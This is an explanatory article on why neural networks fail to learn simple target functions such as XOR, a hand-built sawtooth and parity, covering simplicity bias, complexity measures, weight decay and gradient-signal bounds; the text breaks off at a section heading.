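# Simple target functions that neural networks fail to learn, and how weight regularisation changes what they learn

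## What it means for a network to fail to learn a simple function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure uses examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and changes the weights little by little to make the network's outputs match. This method is used to build current language and image systems, but it fails to learn some functions that can be stated in one line. A classic example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network with a handful of units can compute XOR exactly, but training a network of that size often leaves it wrong on one of the four possible inputs.

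Toy cases like this are useful because the experimenter knows the correct function in full and can check the network on every input. They also allow a clean test of regularisation, a family of methods meant to influence which function a network learns. Many of these methods penalise large weights.

### What a network computes and how training sets it

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through an activation function. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) traces this model back to McCulloch and Pitts. The original activation function was a step, 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. Modern networks usually use functions with a usable slope, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, or the ReLU, max(0, z). Units are arranged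 in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden units. Once all the weights and thresholds are fixed, the network computes a single function.

The target function is the rule that generated the training labels. The intended solution is the function the designer wants on all inputs, including those absent from the training data. The learned solution is the function the trained network computes. In most toy experiments, the target function and the intended solution are the same, and the network fails when its learned solution differs from them.

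Training works by lowering the training loss, which György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, write as an average over the n training examples:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, w)

Here w stands for all the weights together and ℓ(zᵢ, w) is the network's error on example zᵢ. Gradient descent begins at random weights, computes the gradient ∇L(w), which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

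w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate. Each step depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights, so training can get stuck where the loss is flat or slopes towards a shallow basin, even though far better weights exist elsewhere.

In practice, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and momentum averages these estimates over recent steps. Adam uses momentum and also divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient.

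### Why the data cannot choose the function

A training loss of zero determines a network's outputs only on the training inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that fit the data. If there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the data covers m of the inputs, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. For any unseen input, equal numbers of these functions give each of the k outputs. For example, there are 1,024 strings of ten bits, each of which could be labelled yes or no. If the training data labels 1,000 of them, nearly 17 million functions still fit perfectly. For each of the remaining 24 strings, half of those functions output yes.

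One example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Almost everyone guesses f(x) = x, but x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits equally well, and at x = 0 it gives 9, where f(x) = x gives 0. The usual statistical advice, to pick from a small family of candidates, does not decide between them, because each belongs to a family of 361 functions.

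A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it select one function over others that fit the data equally well. The architecture, the optimiser, the loss, the random starting weights and any penalty all contribute to it. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. It often helps, but no bias helps on every problem, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is a poor choice.

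### Representable and learnable

An architecture can represent a function if some setting of its weights computes that function. The function is learnable in practice if training from an ordinary random start finds such a setting with a feasible amount of data and time. Proofs of representability usually construct suitable weights without showing that training would find them. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, proves that certain networks can produce outputs of arbitrary topology (roughly, any pattern of holes), but notes that gradient descent may not consistently reach them.

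A network may be able to express a function exactly even though gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) uses parity as its standard case of this. Parity is whether a bit string has an odd number of ones.

### Four kinds of failure

"The network failed to learn it" can describe four quite different outcomes:

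- *Failure to fit*: the network never gets its own training examples right.
- *Failure to generalise*: it fits the training examples but is wrong on unseen inputs of the same kind.
- *Failure to extrapolate*: it is right on new inputs within the training range and wrong beyond it.
- *Failure of exactness*: it comes close to the rule and never equals it.

A single task can produce more than one of these kinds of failure. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) varies the width of a bottleneck, a narrow layer in an otherwise standard network. With too little capacity, the network could not memorise the data. At widths 4 and 8, it memorised the data but did not generalise within 50,000 training steps. From width 16 upwards, it generalised some time after fitting the data. The delay was about 15,000 steps at width 16 and about 5,000 at widths 64 and 128. Whether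 a network is judged to have failed to generalise can therefore depend on when the experimenter stopped training.

A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set will not reveal a failure to extrapolate. György and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and co-workers on simple reasoning problems, in which transformers (the architecture behind language models) were perfect on new examples from the training distribution but no better than chance on examples from a different distribution, even though the architecture could represent the correct procedure.

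A network can fail to learn a function exactly because of the data alone, as another of their examples shows. The input is a string of d bits, and each half is read as a number. One rule outputs yes when the left number is greater than the right, and the other when it is greater than or equal to the right. The rules differ only when the halves are equal, which happens for one random string in 2^(d/2). With 40 bits that is about one in a million, so no learner can reliably use a few thousand random examples to tell the rules apart. A network could therefore score 99.9999% and still compute the wrong rule.

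### Penalties on the weights

Regularisation changes the inductive bias on purpose. The two most familiar penalties add a term to the training loss:

L2 penalty: L(w) + (λ/2) Σ wᵢ²

L1 penalty: L(w) + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum of squares in the L2 penalty is the square of the weight norm, the usual measure of the size of a network's weights. The L2 penalty's pull on a weight is λwᵢ, which weakens as the weight approaches zero. The L1 penalty pulls on every nonzero weight with the same force λ, so it reduces many small weights to exactly zero.

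Weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η ∇L(w)

Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to the L2 penalty. The gradient of the penalised loss is ∇L(w) + λw, so a descent step gives w − η∇L(w) − ηλw, which is the line above with its terms reordered.

Under Adam, an L2 penalty is no longer equivalent to weight decay. Momentum aside, Adam changes each weight by −ηgᵢ/√vᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for that weight and vᵢ is a running average of gᵢ². If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam also divides the penalty's part of the gradient by √vᵢ. The weight then shrinks by ηλwᵢ/√vᵢ instead of ηλwᵢ, so a weight whose gradients are typically a hundred times larger shrinks by a hundredth as much, relative to its size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no L2 coefficient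 reproduces true weight decay under such an optimiser. Their alternative, AdamW, applies Adam's division only to the loss gradient and shrinks all weights at the same rate. On image classification, it cut test error by about 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that momentum alone also breaks the equivalence. Software libraries have often labelled the L2 penalty "weight decay", so an experiment that reports Adam with weight decay may have used either.

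Both forms can also pull a network away from an exact answer. Apte (2026) works this out in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* for a single weight w with loss (a/2)(w − c)², which is minimised at w = c. Gradient descent with constant weight decay λ settles at w = ac/(a + λ) instead. With a = 1, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, the penalty alone makes the weight settle at about 0.91 instead of 1.

Apte adds that in large modern models, where training data far outnumber weights, weight decay mainly stabilises training and lowers the final loss, and only secondarily prevents overfitting. Muon, which has been displacing AdamW since 2025, also uses the decoupled form of decay. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveys 28 leading language models and finds that every one whose developer disclosed the optimiser was trained with a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Small experiments on known functions mostly concern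 the older purpose of decay, which is to steer the network towards one function that fits the data and away from another.

Some regularisers do not penalise weights. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and early stopping ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving.

### XOR with two hidden units

No single threshold unit can compute XOR, because no straight line separates the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two hidden units are enough, and Frankle and Carbin (2018) give suitable weights for ReLU units in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. One hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). The output unit adds the two values and subtracts one half, so its result is positive exactly when the inputs differ.

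Two sigmoid hidden units can also compute XOR, but training does not always find the right weights. In one informal experiment, such a network kept ending at 75% accuracy, with three of the four inputs right, however the experimenters tuned the settings. With a third hidden unit, it reached 100% on the first run. In the stuck networks, both hidden units computed NOR, which is true only when both inputs are false, and the output unit computed the NOR of their outputs. The result is OR, which differs from XOR only when both inputs are true. The experimenters could then delete one of the three hidden units from the successful network without changing any of its answers, so the extra unit had helped training find a solution but was not needed to compute XOR. They did not establish the cause, but guessed that the extra unit offered a way round ridges in the loss surface and that the starting weights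 were poor.

Published experiments suggest that two sigmoid units do better than this. In *Local minima in training of neural networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) found that two sigmoid units solved XOR in 90% of runs with gradient descent and 79% with Adam, and three units in 100% and 98%. Two ReLU units solved it in only 23% and 28%. But when the researchers moved the four points to make a "flattened" XOR, three sigmoid units succeeded in every run with gradient descent and in none with Adam.

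Brutzkus and Globerson (2018) prove one cause of failure for ReLU units in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* They analyse a network learning XOR from inputs of ±1, with fixed output weights that make some hidden units add to the output and others subtract from it. The smallest version that can represent XOR has two units of each kind. The adding units have to respond to (1,1) and (−1,−1). These inputs point in opposite directions, so each unit initially responds to exactly one of them, and half the time both units respond to the same one. A ReLU gets no gradient from an input it does not respond to. The subtracting units face the same odds on the other two inputs, so the chance that all four inputs initially have a unit responding to them as needed is ½ × ½ = ¼. As a result, training ends with some input wrong in at least 75% of runs. With more than 16 units of each kind, every input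 initially has such a unit with high probability, and gradient descent provably succeeds.

Frankle and Carbin's experiments also suggest that success depends on the starting weights. Over 1,000 runs, networks with two hidden ReLU units learned the right boundary 49.1% of the time, and networks with ten did so 98.5% of the time. Frankle and Carbin then took successful ten-unit networks, removed all but two hidden units, reset those two to their original starting values and trained them again. About 80% of these pairs reached zero loss, compared with 17.6% of randomly initialised pairs.

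That proof does not apply to sigmoid units, which always pass on some gradient. The closest evidence for sigmoid units comes from Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) in *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*. They mapped the loss surface for tanh units, which are similar to sigmoids, with an L2 penalty on all weights. With one or two hidden units, they found local minima that get XOR wrong. With three or more units and a small penalty, the only bad minimum was the one with every weight at zero. This fits the guess about the third unit, but earlier analyses disagreed over whether XOR networks have bad local minima at all, and Mehta and colleagues warn that differently constructed losses may not be comparable.

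### A sawtooth that training leaves out

Gamst and Walker (2017), in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, set the weights of a small ReLU network by hand. The network has one input, one output, five hidden layers of five units each, and 136 weights. In each layer, two units produce a fast sawtooth wave and the other three produce a slow curve made of straight pieces. The output is the sum of the wave and the curve. They used this output as the target function, so a network with the same architecture could fit it perfectly.

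They trained 320,000 fresh networks of the same shape on 320 points of that curve, half with gradient descent plus momentum and half with Adadelta, an adaptive method. Typically, the networks learned the slow curve but missed the sawtooth. Adadelta's best runs came closer, but none reached the perfect fit. Adding data beyond two or three points per straight piece made no difference, so scarce data cannot explain the failure.

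The shape of the loss surface also helps explain why training fails. Gamst and Walker traced low-loss paths between the hand-built weights and the trained ones. Along most of each path the loss is nearly flat and slightly bumpy, and it drops sharply only near the exact solution. A basin this narrow takes up almost no volume in a space of 136 dimensions, so a random start has essentially no chance of landing in it. A larger network, with ten layers of ten units, fit the whole curve closely.

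They designed their example to be hard for its size, so it does not show how often naturally occurring targets behave this way. They also do not regard the outcome as a defect. If the sawtooth is noise, the smooth curve is the better answer, and training has removed the noise without an explicit penalty. The same training run has failed if the sawtooth is part of the intended solution.

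## Different measures of simplicity, and which ones networks follow

The sawtooth in Gamst and Walker's experiment is simple in that a few lines of code produce it, but complicated in that it changes direction many times over a short range, unlike the slowly varying curve that the network learned. Whether a learned solution is simpler than the target function therefore depends on the measure of simplicity. The usual measures give similar results for many functions but very different results for parity.

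### Measures that disagree

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A Boolean function can be written as a string by listing its outputs for all inputs in ascending binary order, so a function of seven bits becomes a string of 128 zeros and ones. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Its value also depends on the programming language, but changing the language shifts it by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. For strings as short as 128 bits, that constant can exceed the differences in complexity between functions.

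Experimenters therefore use compressibility as a stand-in. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that Lempel and Ziv published in 1976. It reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier. The score is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. For example, the function that returns the last of seven bits has the 128-character string 0101…01. This splits into three words (0, then 1, then a long copy of the pattern so far), so it scores 3 × 7 = 21. A constant string of the same length scores 7 by definition.

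DNF length is the number of literals in the shortest OR-of-ANDs formula for the function, where a literal is an input bit or its negation. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) also allows one negation of the whole formula. The parity of two bits is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂), which has four literals. For the parity of k bits, every AND clause must contain all k bits, because flipping a bit missing from the clause would change the parity but not the clause's value. Half of the 2ᵏ inputs have odd parity and each needs its own clause, so the DNF length is k·2ᵏ⁻¹.

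Sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes that alter the output, averaged over all inputs. If true and false are written as −1 and +1, every Boolean function is a unique weighted sum of products of input bits. Its Fourier degree is the number of bits in the largest product with a nonzero weight. The parity of k bits is a single product of those k bits. A function's sensitivity equals the average number of bits in its products, with each product counted in proportion to its squared weight.

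For functions of real numbers, the counterpart is frequency. Fourier analysis splits such a function into sine waves, and Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, average their frequencies k, weighting each by the size of its coefficient f̃(k):

C(f) = Σ f̃(k)·k / Σ f̃(k)

The table applies the Boolean measures to five functions of seven bits.

| Function | A short program | Lempel-Ziv score | DNF length | Sensitivity | Fourier degree |
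|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last bit | x₇ | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | is the sum above 3? | 70 | 140 | 2.19 | 7 |
| Parity of the last four bits | (x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇) mod 2 | 56 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Parity of all seven bits | sum mod 2 | 91 | 448 | 7 | 7 |

All five functions can be written as one-line programs. The other columns distinguish them, but don't always rank them in the same order. Majority has over four times the DNF length of 4-parity but little more than half its sensitivity. Majority and 7-parity have the same Fourier degree, even though 68% of majority's squared Fourier weight lies on single bits and all of 7-parity's lies on the product of all seven bits.

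Seven-bit parity needs 448 literals and has a sensitivity of 7, the maximum on both measures for a function of seven bits. A random function has an average sensitivity of 3.5, so parity is twice as complex by that measure. By the Lempel-Ziv measure, however, parity is simpler than a typical random function. It scores 91, while a random string of 128 bits typically splits into 20 words or more, which gives a score of at least 140.

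### Drawing the weights at random

One way to find out which measure networks follow is to study untrained networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. They drew all its weights at random, recorded the function it computed on all 128 possible inputs, and repeated this many times. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f).

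There are 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, even a hundred million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and all of these had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Plotted against complexity K(f), the probabilities lie under a sloping line:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on the function. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

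The form of the bound comes from a result about computers that run random bits as programs. A particular program of L bits appears with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so outputs with short programs appear far more often than outputs that need long ones. The argument for networks treats the random weights as the random program.

A single threshold unit shows how such a bias can arise, without referring to programs. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) studies a unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, with no adjustable threshold. If the unit has two inputs with weights of size 1 and 2, each choice of signs makes it output 1 on a different number of the four input combinations: three if both weights are positive, two if only the larger is, one if only the smaller is, and none if neither is.

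They prove that this holds for any number of inputs n, so if all sign patterns are equally likely, every count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2⁻ⁿ. With seven inputs, only the function that always outputs 0 has a count of zero, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions share the 1/128 for a count of one, and many more share the 1/128 for a count of 64. Before training begins, lopsided functions are therefore individually much more likely than balanced ones. In the limit of very wide networks, adding ReLU layers makes this bias stronger.

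### How strong the bias has to be

Even if each complex function is rare, a random network may not usually compute a simple one, because there are vastly more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), their combined probability is about 2ᴷ × 2^(−aK). If a = 1, the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If a = 0.5, the functions at one level of complexity are together about a million times more likely than those at a level 40 bits lower.

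Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this matters for learning. They needed a network whose bias they could weaken, but making the random weights larger in a ReLU network barely changed P(f). Doubling a ReLU unit's weights and threshold doubles its output but leaves the bend in the same place, whereas doubling them in a tanh unit makes its curve steeper, more like a step. In a deep tanh network with large weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. In the limit of infinitely many layers, infinite width and ever larger weights, every function becomes equally likely.

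The networks had ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units. Their starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 in the strongly biased version and 8 in the weakly biased one. The researchers trained each on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target function.

The strongly biased network made far fewer errors on simple targets than the weakly biased one. The function it found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network usually found functions more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. An unbiased learner, which picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

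Even in the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. In the strongly biased network, the bias nearly cancelled that growth, so all levels of complexity came up about equally often.

Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition. They trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10 until the networks fit every training image. Larger starting weights and more layers led to more errors on new images. When the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank. They measured complexity by estimating how densely the boundaries between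 classes are packed, since images have no short truth table to compress. There were too many possible functions to repeat the full calculation, so the image results support the explanation only by analogy.

A bias towards simple functions also lowers accuracy on some targets. Averaged over all possible targets, every learner scores 50% on unseen inputs, so a network that beats chance on simple targets must do worse than chance on others. In the 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues report that networks trained on part of parity's truth table can do worse than guessing on the rest.

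### The components that produce the bias

*Neural Redshift* found that not every neural network has a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of points and treated the outputs as an image. They measured the image's complexity by frequency, by the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures correlated closely.

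ReLU networks produced smooth, low-frequency images at every depth and weight size tested. Close relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU, behaved almost the same way. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Adding units to a layer made no difference.

Two standard components of modern networks also keep complexity low. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a layer to a fixed mean and spread, which removed the effect of weight size for every activation function. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the activation function. They gave some of the lowest complexity levels regardless of depth. Multiplying internal values together, as the attention layers of transformers do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks, but transformers with random weights still produced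 low-complexity sequences.

Teney and colleagues showed that gradient descent and a large number of weights were not enough to make a network generalise. They built a network with no bias towards any frequency. Its units are sine waves with fixed frequencies, and its weights set the size and phase of each wave. With random weights, its output resembles white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but the trained network generalised so poorly that they call it practically useless.

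The complexity of a network's function before training correlated strongly with its complexity after training. Architectures biased towards complex functions did better on some targets that are hard for standard networks to learn, such as modular arithmetic.

### Tasks on which the bias hurts

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* searched for better activation functions. The researchers described each function by its values at about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the function to reduce the trained network's error on held-out data. Each repeat used new starting weights and a new split of the data. The procedure did not reward complexity, which the researchers measured afterwards as the total amount by which the network's output rises and falls along straight lines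 between training examples.

For image classification, searching for a better activation function gained almost nothing. Starting from ReLU, the search found a curve very similar to GELU, which practitioners had already adopted by trial and error. ReLU networks did much worse when they had to output the digit in an MNIST image as a number instead of choosing one of ten classes, even though the images and correct answers were the same. On this version of the task, learned activation functions with irregular, jagged shapes improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

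Tabular data gave a similar result. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the correct answer abruptly, so the target function may be highly sensitive to its inputs. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. Networks with a separate learned function for each input column sometimes beat the trees. On small algorithmic tasks, learned activations could eliminate grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

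Complexity does not account for all of these gains. On one dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned activations had the same complexity but reached different accuracies. A single measure of complexity therefore leaves out much of how inductive biases differ.

### Low frequencies first

Random-weight experiments describe a network before training, while other work studies the order in which a network learns during training. Rahaman and co-workers reported in 2018 that ReLU networks learn the low-frequency parts of a target before the high-frequency parts, which is called spectral bias or frequency bias. Kalimeris and co-workers observed a similar order in classification, where a roughly linear classifier accounts for almost all of a network's performance early in training and the network learns the more complex parts later.

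The standard explanation applies to very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. The network then behaves like a linear model, and its error splits into separate patterns that shrink independently:

eₖ(t) = eₖ(0) · exp(−ηλₖt)

Here eₖ(t) is the error in pattern k after t steps, η is the learning rate, and λₖ measures how strongly the network responds to that pattern. In ordinary ReLU networks, smooth patterns have the largest λₖ. Suppose a slow wave has λ = 1 and a fast one has λ = 0.01. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the slow wave, it has removed less than 5% in the fast one. If training stops there, the network has learned little more than the smooth part of its target.

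This calculation leaves out feature learning, in which a network changes its internal representation of the data to suit the task. Mingard points to known datasets on which real networks need far fewer examples than the fixed-representation approximation, so the formula cannot fully explain what networks learn. It is also hard to tell from the order of learning alone how much is due to gradient descent and how much to the architecture, because the rates λₖ depend on the architecture and gradient descent turns them into an order. The 2024 and 2025 results on activation functions show that changing this one component can raise the frequencies a network favours while the training method stays the same.

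### Architecture or gradient descent

Researchers disagree about which of the two mainly causes trained networks to be simple. The case for the architecture begins with the random-weight experiments, in which the bias appears before any training. It also needs evidence that training preserves the bias, and this comes from a comparison with random sampling. Imagine redrawing all the weights until the network happens to fit the training data S. The probability of ending up with a function f that fits the data is

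P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. In this procedure any preference among them comes from P(f). An earlier study by Mingard and three co-workers compared these probabilities with how often SGD found each function, using several architectures on images and film reviews. To a first approximation they matched. Mingard and colleagues found the same for seven-bit functions, and could predict from the random-weight probabilities how complex the learned functions would be, for both the strongly and the weakly biased network.

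Starting weights affect the path of gradient descent as well as P(f), so a change in performance in their experiment could have come from either. That prediction answers this objection because it used no information about the path and still captured the main trends.

Further support comes from work by Chiang and co-workers, cited by Teney and colleagues, in which optimisers that never compute a gradient found networks that generalise well as often as gradient descent did. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also reports that in practice, changing the architecture often has a very large effect on how a network generalises, while changing the optimiser usually has a fairly small one.

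The best argument for the role of gradient descent is that changing its settings changes how well a network generalises, even when the architecture and data stay the same. Keskar and co-workers found that training with small batches gave up to 5% better generalisation than training with large ones. One explanation is that the noise in small batches pushes the weights towards flat regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Later studies attributed much of the gap to the larger number of training steps that small batches allow. For linear classifiers, there is also a proof that when many straight boundaries separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent converges on the one with the widest margin.

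Mingard, who did much of the work on the architecture side, accepts that the optimiser also biases what networks learn. The learning rate and batch size shifted the functions that SGD found away from the random-sampling prediction, often changing the test error too. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. Their evidence favours the architecture as the explanation for the first and leaves much of the second to the optimiser.

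Neither question covers a network that never fits its training data. The comparison with random sampling includes only runs that reach zero training error. Gradient descent can get stuck, as happened with the small XOR networks and the sawtooth, whereas random sampling can't because it redraws all the weights at every attempt. The path of training matters for those failures, however strongly the architecture favours simple functions.

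### Whether networks really favour short programs

The evidence is too weak to conclude that networks approximate an ideal learner that prefers the shortest program. Mingard and colleagues noted in 2019 that the bound is rigorous only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. They also pointed out that the general theory does not explain why networks are biased, only why any bias should favour simple outputs. The network with uniform frequencies, for example, has no such bias.

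The bound is also only an upper limit, so it allows simple functions to be rare, and some are. For five-bit inputs, the 2023 preprint describes a function whose string is 1001 repeated eight times. This function is true exactly when the last two bits are equal, so it is the negation of XOR on those bits and ignores the other three. It never appeared in a hundred million random draws.

DNF length does not fully predict the probabilities either. Mingard randomly drew the weights of a network that corresponds closely to a DNF formula, with each weight restricted to −1, 0 or 1. There are 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, and all but 631 appeared in a hundred million draws. Functions with short DNF formulas were generally the most common, but parities were rarer than other functions with the same DNF length.

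Sensitivity does better on this point, since parity on all the bits has the highest sensitivity of any function. Bhattamishra and co-workers found that transformers learn functions of low sensitivity more readily, and that parity on all the input bits is notably difficult for them. In small Boolean experiments, though, sensitivity, Lempel-Ziv complexity and formula length tend to rise and fall together, so results on most functions do not reveal which measure matters. Parity is informative because the measures rank it differently.

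*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* acknowledges that the experiments do not settle which measure networks follow. It predicts that ordinary fully connected networks follow something close to circuit complexity, the number of logic gates needed to compute the function. A reply to the post distinguishes the length of a program on a general-purpose computer from the information needed to specify a function within a particular model. The two measures can rank functions differently. Parity is evidence against circuit complexity too, because a chain of six XOR gates computes it for seven bits.

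## Parity: when the gradient says almost nothing about the target

A network with 31 hidden ReLU units can represent the parity of 30 bits exactly, but gradient descent fails to learn parities of this size, even in much larger networks. At almost any setting of the weights, the gradient of the loss is nearly the same whichever parity produced the labels, so following it does not bring the network closer to the correct parity.

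### Parity as a system of equations

In its general form, parity labels an input 1 if a subset S of its n positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The learner is given labelled strings but is not told S. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, each defining a different parity. In sparse parity, S has only k positions, with k much smaller than n, which leaves fewer than nᵏ candidates.

Finding S is easy with the right algorithm. Let vᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives a linear equation in the unknowns v, with addition modulo 2. Suppose that n = 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. The equations are:

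v₁ + v₂ = 1

v₂ + v₃ = 1

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third gives v₃ = 1. The second then gives v₂ = 0, and the first gives v₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of the first and third bits. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs n independent equations. For 30 bits, 40 random examples include 30 independent equations more than 99.9% of the time.

A small network can represent any of these functions. Parity depends only on the number of ones in S, so the network has to compute a zigzag function of that count, much like the sawtooth that Gamst and Walker's networks failed to learn. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives the standard construction, which uses |S| + 1 hidden ReLU units, where |S| is the number of bits in S. Its weight norm is at most 6|S|^(3/2), which is under 1,000 for 30 bits.

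Training does not find these weights. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units on randomly chosen parities of n-bit inputs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time.

### How little the gradient depends on the target

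Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain the failure by asking how much the gradient would change if a different parity had produced the labels. With each 1 written as −1 and each 0 as +1, parity is again a product:

p_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S

Parities over two different subsets, S and T, are uncorrelated, meaning that p_S(x)·p_T(x) averages to zero over all inputs. Any bit in both subsets appears twice in the product and cancels, since xᵢ² = 1. At least one bit remains, and the product of the remaining bits is +1 and −1 equally often.

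Now let f_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w, and E the average over all inputs. With squared loss, the loss and its gradient for target p_S are:

L_S(w) = ½ E[(f_w(x) − p_S(x))²]

∇L_S(w) = E[f_w(x) ∇f_w(x)] − E[p_S(x) ∇f_w(x)]

The first term of the gradient is the same for every target, so only the second contains information about S. If g(x) is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a single weight, then the second term for that weight is the correlation between g and the target, c_S = E[p_S(x) g(x)].

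When g is written as a weighted sum of parities, c_S is the weight on p_S. Since the parities are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the squared weights add up to the mean square of g:

Σ c_S² = E[g(x)²], summed over all 2ⁿ subsets S

A fixed total is thus spread over 2ⁿ possible targets, and the average value of c_S² is E[g(x)²]/2ⁿ. Adding up over all the network's weights gives the bound:

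Var(∇L_S(w)) ≤ G(w)²/2ⁿ

Here the variance is over a random choice of S, and G(w)² is the mean squared length of ∇f_w(x). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for any family of uncorrelated targets with mean square at most 1, except that the size of the family replaces 2ⁿ. The bound also holds for common classification losses.

For n = 30, there are 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 parities. The part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/√(2³⁰), or G/32,768. Fewer than one parity in a thousand gives a gradient that differs from the average over all parities by more than G/1,000.

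Training has to detect this tiny signal despite the noise from random sampling. A batch of B random examples estimates the gradient with an error of roughly G/√B, so reducing the error to G/32,768 takes about a billion examples per step, which is the number of possible 30-bit strings. Rounding is also a problem for longer strings. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, while the target affects the gradient at around the fifth digit for 30 bits and the tenth for 60. *The subset parity learning problem*, an online post, compares training to searching for treasure with a device whose "warmer" and "colder" readings are almost entirely random.

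The bound applies at any weights chosen without knowledge of the target, such as random starting weights. After one step, the weights are nearly the same for almost every parity, so the next gradient is also nearly the same, and so on. More layers or units do not help, because the architecture affects the bound only through G. The derivation assumes uniformly random inputs and a target drawn from a large family. Shamir proved a similar result in 2016 for real-valued inputs, where the target is a periodic function of a weighted sum with unknown weights.

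### The statistical-query bound

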